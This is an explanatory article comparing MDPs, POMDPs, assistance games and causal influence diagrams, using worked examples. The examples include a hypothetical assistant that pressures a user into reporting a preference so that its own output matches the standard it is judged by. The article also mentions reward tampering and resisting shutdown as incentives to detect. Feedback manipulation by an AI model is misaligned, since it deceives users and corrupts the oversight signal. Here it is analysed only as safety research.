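# Causal influence diagrams, MDPs, POMDPs and assistance games as descriptions of an agent's objectives

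## The four formalisms and one example written in each

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions to maximize some quantity. To reason about an agent, one first has to specify that quantity, what the agent can do and what it can see. Four of the notations for this recur in work on AI safety. The Markov decision process (MDP) and its partially observable version (POMDP) come from operations research and underlie much of reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. The assistance game adds a second player, a human who knows the objective when the machine does not. The causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of the decision problem, derived from the influence diagrams of decision analysis.

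The choice among the four formalisms matters because safety researchers want to know both what an agent will do and whether it has a reason to tamper with its reward, sway the people whose feedback it learns from, resist shutdown or gather power. Such a reason can be easy to spot in one notation and invisible in another, even when both describe the same situation.

### MDPs and POMDPs

In an MDP, the agent always sees the full state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$, where $S$ is a finite set of states and $A$ is a finite set of actions. The transition function $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s, a)$ gives the expected immediate reward for that action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and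 reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. Its worth is its expected return, the reward it collects on average over a whole run. For a task of $k$ steps that is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. For a task with no fixed end the sum runs to infinity, and each $r_t$ carries a weight $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that keeps the total finite. One can also read $\gamma$ as a chance of survival, since the expected total is the same if the run stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step.

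In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) list the assumptions behind modelling a task as an MDP: the world moves in time steps, it has a well-defined state at each step, the agent freely selects its actions, the transition probabilities do not change over time, and the designer can assign a reward to every state so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. They go on to dispute the last assumption.

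The POMDP drops full sight. It keeps $S$, $A$, $T$ and $R$ and adds a finite set $\Omega$ of observations and a function $O(s', a, o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Since the agent cannot look up the state, it has to carry a summary of its past, and the summary that Kaelbling and colleagues use is the belief state $b$, a probability distribution over the states. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

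$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. Their example is a row of four squares with a goal on the third. The robot recognises the goal when it is there but cannot tell the other three squares apart, and it starts with a belief of one third on each of those. It then tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9. Otherwise it moves west. If either move would take it off the end of the row, it stays where it is. If it does not see the goal after this step, its belief becomes 0.1 on the first square, 0.45 on the second and 0.45 on the fourth.

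The agent keeps a whole distribution over states, rather than just the most probable state, because it needs to know how unsure it is. A lost robot, for example, may do better to read a sign than to act on its best guess, and it can only work that out by tracking its uncertainty. Once the agent has the belief state, no further detail about past actions and observations improves its decisions. The POMDP has no separate category for information-gathering. Reading a sign is an action like any other, and an entry in $O$ makes it informative.

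### Assistance games

So far there is one agent, and the reward function belongs to the problem's description. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a model in which the machine does not know the reward function and has to learn it from a person. They named the model after inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring a reward function from behaviour; most later papers call it an assistance game. It has two players, a human $\mathbf{H}$ and a robot $\mathbf{R}$, and the tuple is

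$$M = \langle S, \{A^{\mathbf{H}}, A^{\mathbf{R}}\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

Each player has a set of actions, and the transition function $T(s' \mid s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}})$ depends on both players' actions. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. The game begins with an initial state and one parameter $\theta$ drawn from the distribution $P_0$. Only the human observes $\theta$, though both players know $P_0$. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)$, at every step. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards.

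The parameter can be almost anything that specifies a goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give the example of a coding assistant for which $\theta$ is the set of tests that the program should pass. In their experiments, an assistant helps build houses in Minecraft, and $\theta$ is the finished house, which has more than $10^{400}$ possible values. Papers differ on the order of play. In the 2016 definition, both players act at the same time and then see each other's actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, let the human move first within each step, so that the robot can respond to the human's action before the state changes.

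### Influence diagrams, and what makes one causal

An influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes, often diamonds, stand for the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises. Chance nodes stand for all other variables. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link, and it means that the agent knows the variable at the arrow's tail when it decides. The agent's policy may depend only on variables linked to the decision in this way.

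Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, define the arrows into chance nodes of an ordinary influence diagram as representing probabilistic dependence, and conclude that such a diagram does not adequately represent cause and effect. Their companion paper, *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, explains that the information is in the missing arrows. A missing arrow represents a conditional independence, which means that once we know the values of certain other variables, learning one variable's value gives no further information about another.

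An example in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how two diagrams can have the same probabilities but different causal meanings. A machine-learning system recommends a calorie intake, and its utility is the user's fitness. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on a fitness tracker, but the system sees only the step count. A diagram with the arrow from activity to step count reversed can represent the same probabilities, because the two are still correlated. But the reversed arrow is absurd as a causal claim, because it would mean that shaking the tracker makes its owner more active.

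A causal influence diagram excludes the second version. Its arrows into chance and utility nodes stand for causal influence, so if someone intervenes to set a variable from outside, only the variables downstream of it can change. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) say that a diagram should have a directed path from $X$ to $Y$ exactly when an outside change to $X$ could affect $Y$. That still leaves the modeler some freedom, especially over whether to show the state of the world as one node or several.

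This gives the basic rule for reading incentives off a diagram. Influencing $X$ can be a means to reward only if $X$ lies on a directed path from a decision node to a utility node, because the agent must be able to affect $X$, $X$ must be able to affect the reward, and effects travel only along arrows. Information links count as part of a path, since an agent can change what it will know later and so change what it will do. In the fitness example, no arrow leads from the calorie recommendation to physical activity, so the system cannot raise fitness through activity, even though activity matters a great deal to fitness.

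Everitt and colleagues stress in the paper on reward tampering that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ permits $Y$ to depend on $X$, but $Y$'s probabilities may be the same whatever the value of $X$. For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that whenever the path required by the rule exists, some choice of numbers for that diagram produces the incentive.

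### A user, an assistant and two products

A small example, invented for comparison, can be written in all four notations. A user wants one of two products, a or b, each with probability 0.5, and only the user knows which. The assistant acts twice. First it either asks the user, which reduces its reward by 0.2 and yields a true report, or presses the user, which doesn't change its reward and always yields the report "a". Then it makes one product. It receives a reward of 1 if the product matches a standard and 0 otherwise.

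An assistant can be judged by what the user reports wanting or by what the user actually wants. Laidlaw and colleagues object to training on human feedback because annotators can be fooled into approving unhelpful actions, whereas the assistant's score in an assistance game depends on the true reward function, whatever the feedback was.

The example can be written **as a flat MDP, with the report as the standard**, using four states. State 1 is the start, state 2 follows the report "a", state 3 follows the report "b", and state 4 is the end. With no discounting, the whole problem fits in six rows.

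| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ask | 2 or 3, each with probability 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 1 | press | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | make a | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | make b | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | make a | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | make b | 4 | 1 |

The model is flat, meaning that each state is only a label. Consistently renumbering states 1 to 4 gives the same model with the same best policy. The user's wish is reflected only in the 0.5 in the first row, and a reader who had only the table could not tell that this number describes a person's preferences.

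**As a POMDP, with the wish as the standard.** The reward now depends on the user's wish, which the assistant cannot see, so the wish has to be part of the state. The five states are the four combinations of wish (a or b) and stage (first or second), plus an end state. The initial belief puts 0.5 on each wish at the first stage. Asking and pressing both lead to the second stage and leave the wish unchanged, but they differ in immediate reward and in the observation that follows. After asking, $O$ gives probability 1 to the report that names the true wish. After pressing, it gives probability 1 to "a" whatever the wish. At the second stage, making the product that the user wants earns a reward of 1, and making the other earns 0.

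If the assistant asks and hears "a", its belief that the user wants a becomes $1 \times 0.5 / 0.5 = 1$. If it presses and hears "a", the belief stays at $1 \times 0.5 / 1 = 0.5$, because in this version the report after pressing gives no information about what the user wants. The modeller could instead have made the report a component of the state, with an observation that reveals it. The POMDP would have had the same optimal behaviour, and nothing in the formalism favours one arrangement over the other.

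In the **assistance game**, the hidden parameter $\theta$ is the wish, so $\Theta = \{a, b\}$, with probability 0.5 on each value. The robot can ask, press, make a or make b, and the human can say "a" or "b". The world states are start, asked, pressed and end. Two steps suffice with the order of play that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use. In the first step, the robot asks or presses, and the human's action has no effect. In the second, the human speaks, and the robot hears this and then makes a product. Both players lose 0.2 if the robot asked, and both gain 1 if the product matches $\theta$.

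The POMDP version models the human's report as a sensor reading. In the assistance game, the human is a second player who chooses what to say, so the example must also specify the human's policy, which the other versions don't need. Here the human truthfully reports $\theta$ in the state asked and says "a" in the state pressed. The robot's task is to find a best response, the policy that maximises the shared return against this fixed human policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes a model that closely resembles the second step. In each round, the human's policy maps a private preference to an action, the assistant's policy maps that action to one of its own, and the reward depends on the preference and both actions. The model has no counterpart to the first step, in which the assistant chooses whether to ask or press the human.

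Forcing the report standard into the tuple as well, as a reward for matching what the human last said, would remove the hidden objective that the game is meant to describe, because $\theta$ would no longer affect anyone's payoff.

**As causal influence diagrams.** Both diagrams have the same six nodes: two decisions (the first action and the product), two chance nodes (the wish and the report), and two utilities (the cost of asking and the match between product and standard). The arrows are as follows.

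| Arrow | Kind | Report is the standard | Wish is the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| wish → report | causal | yes | yes |
| first action → report | causal | yes | yes |
| first action → cost | causal | yes | yes |
| first action → product | information link | yes | yes |
| report → product | information link | yes | yes |
| product → match | causal | yes | yes |
| report → match | causal | yes | no |
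| wish → match | causal | no | yes |

Changing the standard required a new set of states in the move from MDP to POMDP, but in the causal influence diagram it only requires changing where one arrow starts. The diagram has no link from the wish to either decision, which represents the fact that the assistant does not know the wish.

To turn the graph into a model, we specify that the wish is a or b with probability 0.5 each, that the report equals the wish after asking and "a" after pressing, that asking subtracts 0.2 from the reward, and that a match adds 1. Raising the penalty for asking to 0.9 may well change the best policy, but it doesn't change the diagram. The MDP table gives all the numbers but doesn't show which variables they concern.

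The path rule implies that changing what the user wants cannot be a means to reward in either diagram, because no arrow enters the wish and so no path from a decision passes through it. This result depends on the diagrams being correct. If pressing people sometimes changes what they want, an arrow from the first action to the wish is missing, and the conclusion fails when the wish is the standard. The report does lie on a path from the first action to the match in both diagrams. In one, the report affects the match directly, and in the other it does so only through the assistant's choice of product.

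### Three questions to put to a formalism

The most familiar question is what the best policy is. We can answer it in any of the four notations once the numbers are specified, but not from a diagram without numbers. For the flat MDP, a short calculation backwards from state 4 is enough.

That policy could be best for different reasons. An assistant might press the user because doing so sets the standard by which its work will later be judged, or because asking a question is more trouble than the answer is worth. It would behave the same way in both cases, but a designer would want to know the reason, since only the first is a fault in the objective.

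The diagram also shows where a change to the set-up would take effect. If asking became free, the function behind the cost node would change. If the user learned to withstand pressure, the function behind the report would change. If the designer switched the standard from the report to the wish, the tail of a single arrow would move. With the six-row table, someone must first work out which rows a change would alter, and the table lacks the variable needed to represent the switch of standard.

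## 1984–2003: translating between influence diagrams and factored MDPs and POMDPs

Ronald Howard and James Matheson devised influence diagrams for decision analysts, who advise on large decisions such as whether to drill an oil well. Later authors cite their paper under either 1981 or 1984. Markov decision processes were used in operations research and control engineering, where the same choice recurs many times. By the 1990s AI researchers were using both, and had to work out how far the two describe the same problems.

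### Solving a diagram

Hansen (2020), in *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams*, illustrates the notation with a classic textbook problem. A driller believes that a site is dry with probability 0.5, wet with probability 0.3 and soaked with oil with probability 0.2. Drilling loses 70 at a dry site, earns 50 at a wet one and earns 200 at a soaked one. Before deciding, the driller can pay 10 for a seismic test. The probability of each test result depends on the oil:

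| Result | Dry | Wet | Soaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed pattern | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| open pattern | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| diffuse pattern | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The diagram has two decisions (test and drill), two chance nodes (oil and result) and two utilities (the cost of the test and the profit from drilling). Arrows run from the oil and the test decision to the result. Information links run from the test decision and the result to the drilling decision, but not from the oil, because the driller cannot observe it directly.

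Analysts at first solved such problems by expanding the diagram into a decision tree, with a branch for every sequence of choices and outcomes, and working backwards from the tips. In 1986, Ross Shachter published a method that doesn't need the tree. As *A POMDP Approach to Influence Diagram Evaluation* describes it, the method removes nodes from the diagram one at a time without changing the best achievable value.

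Solving the oil problem starts with averaging over the oil, because the driller never sees it. This gives an expected profit from drilling of 87.5 after a closed pattern, about 32.9 after an open one and about −30.5 after a diffuse one. The next step is the drilling decision. The driller should drill after a closed or open pattern, but not after a diffuse one. The three patterns have probabilities 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41, so averaging over them gives 32.5, or 22.5 after paying for the test. Drilling without a test is worth 20, so the driller should test.

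For decisions $D_1, \ldots, D_n$ in that order, Hansen writes the maximum expected utility (MEU) as

$$\mathrm{MEU} = \sum_{Y_1}\max_{D_1}\cdots\sum_{Y_n}\max_{D_n}\sum_{X}\;\prod_{C} P(C\mid \mathrm{pa}(C))\;\sum_{R} R(\mathrm{pa}(R)).$$

Here $Y_i$ is the set of variables the agent sees just before decision $D_i$, $X$ is the set it never sees, and $\mathrm{pa}$ denotes the parents of a node, the nodes with arrows into it. The product runs over all chance variables $C$ and the last sum over all utility nodes $R$. We evaluate the expression from right to left, averaging over chance variables and maximising over decisions. The order matters because maximising before averaging would let the agent choose using knowledge it does not have.

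The original diagrams had a single utility function instead of such a sum, so they were a poor fit for MDPs, where the agent adds up a reward from every step. *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams* (Tatman and Shachter, 1990) added the super value node, which combines several smaller value nodes, for example by adding them. The graph then shows which variables each part of the utility depends on, and removing a node changes only the parts that involve it. In an MDP with four states, two actions and five steps, a single utility function over the whole run needs a value for each of $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences of states and actions, while five separate rewards need 40 values in all. With the utility split up, removing nodes from the last step to the first amounts to dynamic programming, the standard method for MDPs, which finds the best action in each state at the last step and then works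 back one step at a time.

### From a Markov model to a diagram

With additive utilities, a modeller can represent any MDP or POMDP with a fixed number of steps as an influence diagram by unrolling it into a separate set of nodes for each step $t$.

| Part of the model | What to draw |
|---|---|
| state and action at step $t$ | chance node $S_t$ and decision node $A_t$ |
| transition function $T$ | arrows from $S_t$ and $A_t$ to $S_{t+1}$, with $T$ as the probability table there |
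| reward | utility node $R_t$, with arrows from $S_t$ and $A_t$ |
| full sight (MDP) | information link from $S_t$ to $A_t$ |
| partial sight (POMDP) | no link from $S_t$ to $A_t$; instead a chance node $O_t$ with arrows from $S_t$ and $A_{t-1}$, and links to $A_t$ from all observations so far and all earlier actions |
| unknown transition function | chance node $\Theta^T$ with an arrow to every later state and no information link |
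| unknown reward function | chance node $\Theta^R$ with an arrow to every reward and no information link |

An influence diagram of an MDP looks quite different from the usual picture, in which each circle is a state and each arrow a possible move. The influence diagram has a node for each time step and none for the individual states, as Everitt and colleagues point out in an appendix to the paper with the fitness-tracker example. If the agent knows the MDP, one link from the current state to the current action is enough, because the Markov property makes the past irrelevant.

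That changes once the transition function is unknown. Suppose that an attempt to open a door works with probability 0.9 if the lock is good and 0.3 if it is faulty, and that the agent considers the two equally likely. The first attempt then has a 0.6 chance of success. After one success, the probability that the lock is good rises to $0.45/0.6 = 0.75$, and the chance of success on the next attempt is also 0.75. Even if the door is shut again, as it was at the start, the agent's best action can be different. So the diagram needs information links from past states and actions, and also from past rewards if the reward function is unknown. Alternatively, the modeller can make the quality of the lock a hidden part of the state that never changes, which turns an MDP with unknown parameters into a POMDP with known ones. Everitt and colleagues do this in their comparison of safety frameworks to keep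 the diagrams small.

The table doesn't specify whether the agent sees its own rewards. Hansen's diagram of a POMDP has no information links from rewards, whereas Everitt and colleagues include them because a reward can reveal information about the hidden state. The two diagrams can have different best policies. For example, if the assistant from the first section made two products in a row for the same user and saw its reward after the first, it would know what the user wants before making the second.

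Translating the six-row table from the first section gives a correct diagram with only a state, an action and a reward at each step. Under the path rule, influencing the second state might be a means to reward, but the diagram has no node for the user's wish or the report.

Unrolling also loses information. An MDP with no fixed end has no finite diagram, so the modeller has to cut it off at some step. With discounting, the error can be small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, everything after step 50 adds at most $0.9^{50}/(1-0.9) \approx 0.05$ to a total that could reach 10. But the cut creates a deadline that the task does not have. In the last step drawn, the agent has no reason to preserve anything for later, so a reader who looked only at that step would miss any incentive that depends on a future.

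The graph also loses stationarity, the assumption that the transition function is the same at every step. The unrolled diagram has a separate probability table at each state node, and nothing in the graph shows that the tables are equal. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey that first appeared in 1999, draws a stationary process with only two time slices, "now" and "next", which the reader understands to repeat. That drawing keeps both the stationarity and the open-ended horizon, but it is a template for a diagram rather than a complete one.

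A smaller difficulty arises when one outcome removes part of the problem. The oil diagram has a node for the test result even if nobody runs the test. In that case, Hansen assigns each pattern a probability of 1/3, so the result carries no information. An MDP could go directly from the state "no test" to the drilling decision. Everitt and colleagues list this difficulty among the limitations of causal influence diagrams, and recommend decision trees or game trees when the structure of a later part depends on an earlier outcome.

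### From a diagram back to a POMDP

The reverse translation assumes one decision maker who forgets nothing. It has six steps.

1. Put the decisions in the order in which the agent makes them. There must be a directed path through all of them, a condition known as regularity.
2. Sort the chance variables by when the agent sees them: before the first decision, between two particular decisions, or never.
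3. Let the state at each stage hold the stage number and the variables that already have values, including past actions and observations that still have arrows to later nodes.
4. Let the observation at each stage be the variables that the agent sees just before that decision.
5. After each action, draw values for the variables that now depend only on settled ones, parents before children. This defines the transition function.
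6. Pay out each utility, without discounting, as soon as all its parents have values.

For the oil problem this gives seven states: three levels of oil at each of two stages, plus an end state. The seismic pattern is an observation, and the state doesn't need to include it because its only arrow goes to the drilling decision. After a test shows a closed pattern, the driller's belief is about 0.21 for dry, 0.375 for wet and 0.42 for soaked, and the expected value of drilling is 87.5, as before.

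Hansen writes that every finite-horizon POMDP has an influence diagram, but that only "many" influence diagrams have a finite-horizon POMDP. The difficult cases include actions with delayed effects, observations that arrive late and rewards that depend on what happened several steps earlier. However, Boutilier and colleagues note that the Markov property belongs to a model, not to the system it describes. If the next state depends on the last $k$ states, putting all $k$ into an enlarged state restores the property. The six steps above do this, so a POMDP exists for every finite diagram that meets the two assumptions. The main objection is its size. If one utility depends on ten binary variables that arise at ten different stages, the state has to keep all of them until the end, when they have 1,024 possible combinations.

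The traditions also use the word "state" differently. Boutilier and Poole, in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* (1996), explain that the state in a POMDP describes the system under control and does not include actions or observations. An influence diagram represents all three as variables. Someone asking what an agent gains by changing an observation can therefore refer to its node in the diagram, whereas in the POMDP the observation appears only as an output of the function $O$.

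### Factored models

The comparison so far has favoured diagrams because the MDPs have been flat. Boutilier and colleagues explain that flat models were adequate for operations researchers, since an analyst would build each one by hand and leave out whatever seemed irrelevant. AI researchers wanted software to solve problems posed by people without that modelling skill, and such problems are described as lists of features.

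Their running example is an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Six features describe its situation: the robot's location (five values), the laboratory's tidiness (five values), and four yes-or-no features for whether mail is waiting, whether the robot is carrying mail, whether there is a request for coffee, and whether the robot is carrying coffee. That makes $5 \times 5 \times 2^4 = 400$ states, and one more yes-or-no feature would double the number. A flat model treats the 400 combinations as values of a single variable, while a factored model keeps the six features separate and specifies how each action affects each one.

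Boutilier and Poole use a similar robot example with five binary variables: whether it is raining, the robot has an umbrella, the robot is wet, the user wants coffee, and the user has coffee. Each action has its own two-slice network, which links the five variables before the action to the same five after it. After going out for coffee, the robot is wet if it was already wet, or if it is raining and the robot has no umbrella. This rule depends on three variables, so a full table has eight rows, while a tree of questions has four leaves. Another action checks whether the user wants coffee. It changes none of the five variables and returns the observation "yes" with probability 0.8 if the user wants coffee and 0.1 if not. The reward tree needs only six values to cover all 32 states.

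To turn these networks into an influence diagram, Boutilier and Poole add a decision node for the choice of action, with an arrow to every variable on the "after" side. Each variable's tree first branches on the robot's action, then continues with the tree for that action. Some independences that are visible in the factored POMDP's separate networks become harder to see. For example, checking on the user doesn't change wetness, so in that action's network the only arrow into "wet after" comes from "wet before". The merged diagram also has arrows from rain and umbrella, because they affect wetness when the robot fetches coffee. That they have no effect when the robot checks on the user is recorded only in the probability tables.

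Factoring can greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed to describe an action's effects. Suppose a state consists of ten binary variables, and the next value of each depends on three variables in the current state. Each variable needs one probability for each of the $2^3 = 8$ combinations of its parents' values, so an action needs 80 probabilities. Without factoring, the table for an action has a row for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, and each row needs 1,023 probabilities, since they must sum to 1 and the last follows from the others. The total is $1{,}024 \times 1{,}023 = 1{,}047{,}552$, about 13,000 times as many.

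The saving comes from the missing arrows. If each new value depended on all ten current variables, the action would need 10,240 probabilities. If each could also depend on the new values of the variables before it in the list, the count would be $2^{10} + 2^{11} + \cdots + 2^{19}$, or 1,047,552 again. Writing a state as a list of variables therefore saves nothing by itself.

An influence diagram of the same problem has the same variables, parents and 80 numbers per action, so it is smaller than a flat MDP but no smaller than a factored one. A factored POMDP also has named variables, missing arrows and a reward that depends on only some of the variables. Boutilier and Poole even describe the arrows in their networks as causal influences. A causal influence diagram adds a causal reading of every arrow, and information links that show what the agent knows at each decision. In a POMDP, what the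 agent knows follows from the observation function and the assumption of perfect memory.

Flattening a factored model doesn't change which policy is best, because the flat table keeps the probability of every transition. But it loses the variable names, and a missing arrow survives only as a pattern in the numbers. To check for that pattern, a reader would first have to work out which combination of values each of the 1,024 labels stands for. Boutilier and colleagues describe a related loss in their office example, where new mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step whatever the robot does. The flat table for "move clockwise" combines this with the effect of the robot's movement, so a reader would have to compare the tables for all the robot's actions to find out whether it can make mail arrive.

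A modeller also cannot always separate the two effects afterwards. If mail arrives in the same step that the robot tries to pick it up, the outcome depends on which happened first. To describe the arrival and the pick-up separately, the modeller has to assume an order, whereas the flat table needs only the combined result.

### Remembering and forgetting

In a standard influence diagram, the agent at each decision knows everything it knew before, an assumption called no-forgetting. Its policy assigns an action to every possible history of actions and observations. POMDP methods instead replace the history with a belief state.

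A maze in Hansen's paper shows how much this can matter. A robot starts in one of 23 cells, chosen at random, and has ten moves to reach a goal. It has four actions and can sense only which neighbouring cells are walls, which gives 13 possible observations. There are therefore $52^{10}$ possible histories, more than $10^{17}$. The traditional method for influence diagrams failed to solve even the last step after many hours. Incremental pruning, a POMDP method, solved the whole problem in less than a second.

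It could do so because any fixed plan for the remaining steps has an expected reward from each cell, and its value under a belief is the average of these rewards, weighted by the belief. Each plan therefore gives a linear function of the belief, and the optimal value at each belief is the highest of these functions. The method keeps the functions that are highest at some belief and discards the rest. For the last move there are four, one per action. One step earlier there could be $4 \times 4^{13}$, more than 268 million, because a plan chooses one of four actions and then responds to each of the 13 observations in one of four ways. In this maze almost all of them can be discarded, and 123 functions cover all ten steps. Hansen warns that the maze is an easy case, since in the worst case the number of functions grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. He then builds an algorithm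 for influence diagrams that can use histories for some variables and beliefs for others.

Another solution is to let the agent forget. In 2001 Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson introduced the limited-memory influence diagram, in which the agent knows only the variables with an explicit information link to the current decision. Khaled and Hansen (2013), in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, describe a trade-off between the quality of a strategy and the difficulty of finding it. In the maze, a robot that reacts only to its latest observation needs a policy with 13 entries for each step. With full memory and no belief state, the policy for the tenth step alone has about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ entries. Limited-memory diagrams can also represent decision makers who never shared a memory. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012)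 gives the example of a team whose members decide independently of one another.

An agent can sometimes forget information without doing worse. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013; first presented in 2000) starts from an ordinary influence diagram and deletes the information links that an optimal policy does not need. The smaller diagram has an equally good solution and takes less memory and time to solve. Everitt and colleagues add that the order of the deletions does not affect the final graph, but that the test for unneeded links can miss some when the agent does not have perfect recall.

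Forgetting can also make a problem harder. Suppose that the assistant from the first section forgets whether it asked or pressed the user, so that only the report has an information link to the choice of product, and that the standard is what the user really wants. The best strategy is still to ask and then make whatever the user reports, which is worth $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. But an algorithm that improves one decision at a time can fail to find it if it starts from "press, then always make a", which is worth 0.5. Changing only the first decision lowers the value to 0.3, because asking subtracts 0.2 and the assistant ignores the answer. Changing only the second doesn't raise the value, because a user under pressure always says "a". The algorithm therefore stops at 0.5.

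This cannot happen with full memory, because the calculation computes the best product separately for each combination of first action and report, including those the current strategy never reaches. It therefore shows that asking is worthwhile. Without full memory, the decisions have to be optimised together.

### How hard each model is to solve

Solving a flat MDP with $n$ steps by working backwards takes about $n \times |S|^2 \times |A|$ multiplications, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 1,024 states, four actions and ten steps, that is about 42 million, which a computer can do quickly. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The input here is the flat table,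 which grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the result does not guarantee that a factored model can be solved in time polynomial in its own size.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that the flat POMDP is PSPACE-complete, even when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a modest amount of memory. Its hardest problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the agent receives no observations, the problem becomes NP-complete, which is probably easier. A plan is then a list of actions short enough to write down and check.

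*The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* reports that finding the best strategy for a limited-memory influence diagram is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. It remains NP-hard even when there is at most one route between any two nodes, no decision has information links, each variable has a bounded number of values, and the treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree, is only two.

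The hardness result concerns exact solutions. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) shows that when both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best value in time polynomial in the problem size and the required accuracy. Without the bound on the number of values, no such algorithm exists, on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. These results describe the worst case. In tests on randomly generated diagrams with up to 150 variables and $10^{64}$ possible strategies, an exact algorithm by Mauá and colleagues outperformed one of the best existing methods.

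## 2016–2018: the assistance game and its reduction to a POMDP

Unlike most of the decision makers in the previous section, a household robot would not know what to maximise, because people find it hard to write down what they want. It could use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in this. First, a robot that adopted the inferred function as its own might watch someone make coffee every morning and end up wanting coffee for itself. Second, IRL assumes an expert who ignores the observer, but an expert who just makes one cup efficiently teaches the robot less than one who also explains the steps and points out the spare supplies.

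The assistance game deals with both flaws. The robot's objective never changes: it maximises the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The human is a player who can choose how to act in front of the robot. Both players see the same states and actions, so their policies differ in only one input:

$$\pi^{\mathbf{H}}: [A^{\mathbf{H}} \times A^{\mathbf{R}} \times S]^* \times \Theta \to A^{\mathbf{H}}, \qquad \pi^{\mathbf{R}}: [A^{\mathbf{H}} \times A^{\mathbf{R}} \times S]^* \to A^{\mathbf{R}}.$$

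The star stands for a history of any length. Only the human's policy takes the reward parameter $\theta$ as an input.

### Why the human is a player

Alan Fern and colleagues had already described a similar model, the hidden-goal MDP, in which an assistant helps someone whose goal is an unobserved part of the state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as a special case of their game in which $\theta$ is a goal, except that Fern's model makes the person part of the environment. The person's behaviour is then a given function of the goal and the situation, so the assistant can learn from it, but the person cannot choose to be more informative. In an assistance game, the human is a player and shares in the reward from everything the robot does later. The human can therefore benefit from giving up a little reward now to teach the robot about $\theta$, even though the reward function has no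 term for teaching.

In one example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human acts first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

The robot has nothing more to learn when it acts, so it should do whatever is best for $\bar\theta$, the average $\theta$ in its belief. Fifty of each is always worth 50, and 90 staples are worth $90(1 - \bar\theta)$. Fifty of each is therefore the best choice when $\bar\theta$ lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

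A lone expert makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5, and one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. If the robot expects this and sees two staples, it concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each. For a human with $\theta = 0.49$, the two choices compare as follows.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
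|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 on the first move, the human gains 4.10 on the second. In general, making two staples gives a total of $92(1-\theta)$ and making one of each gives 51. These are equal at $\theta = 41/92$, about 0.446. The same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, about 0.554, so a human whose $\theta$ is between these values should make one of each. The robot has no reason to change its response, since two staples now imply that $\theta$ is below 41/92, and making 90 staples is still best.

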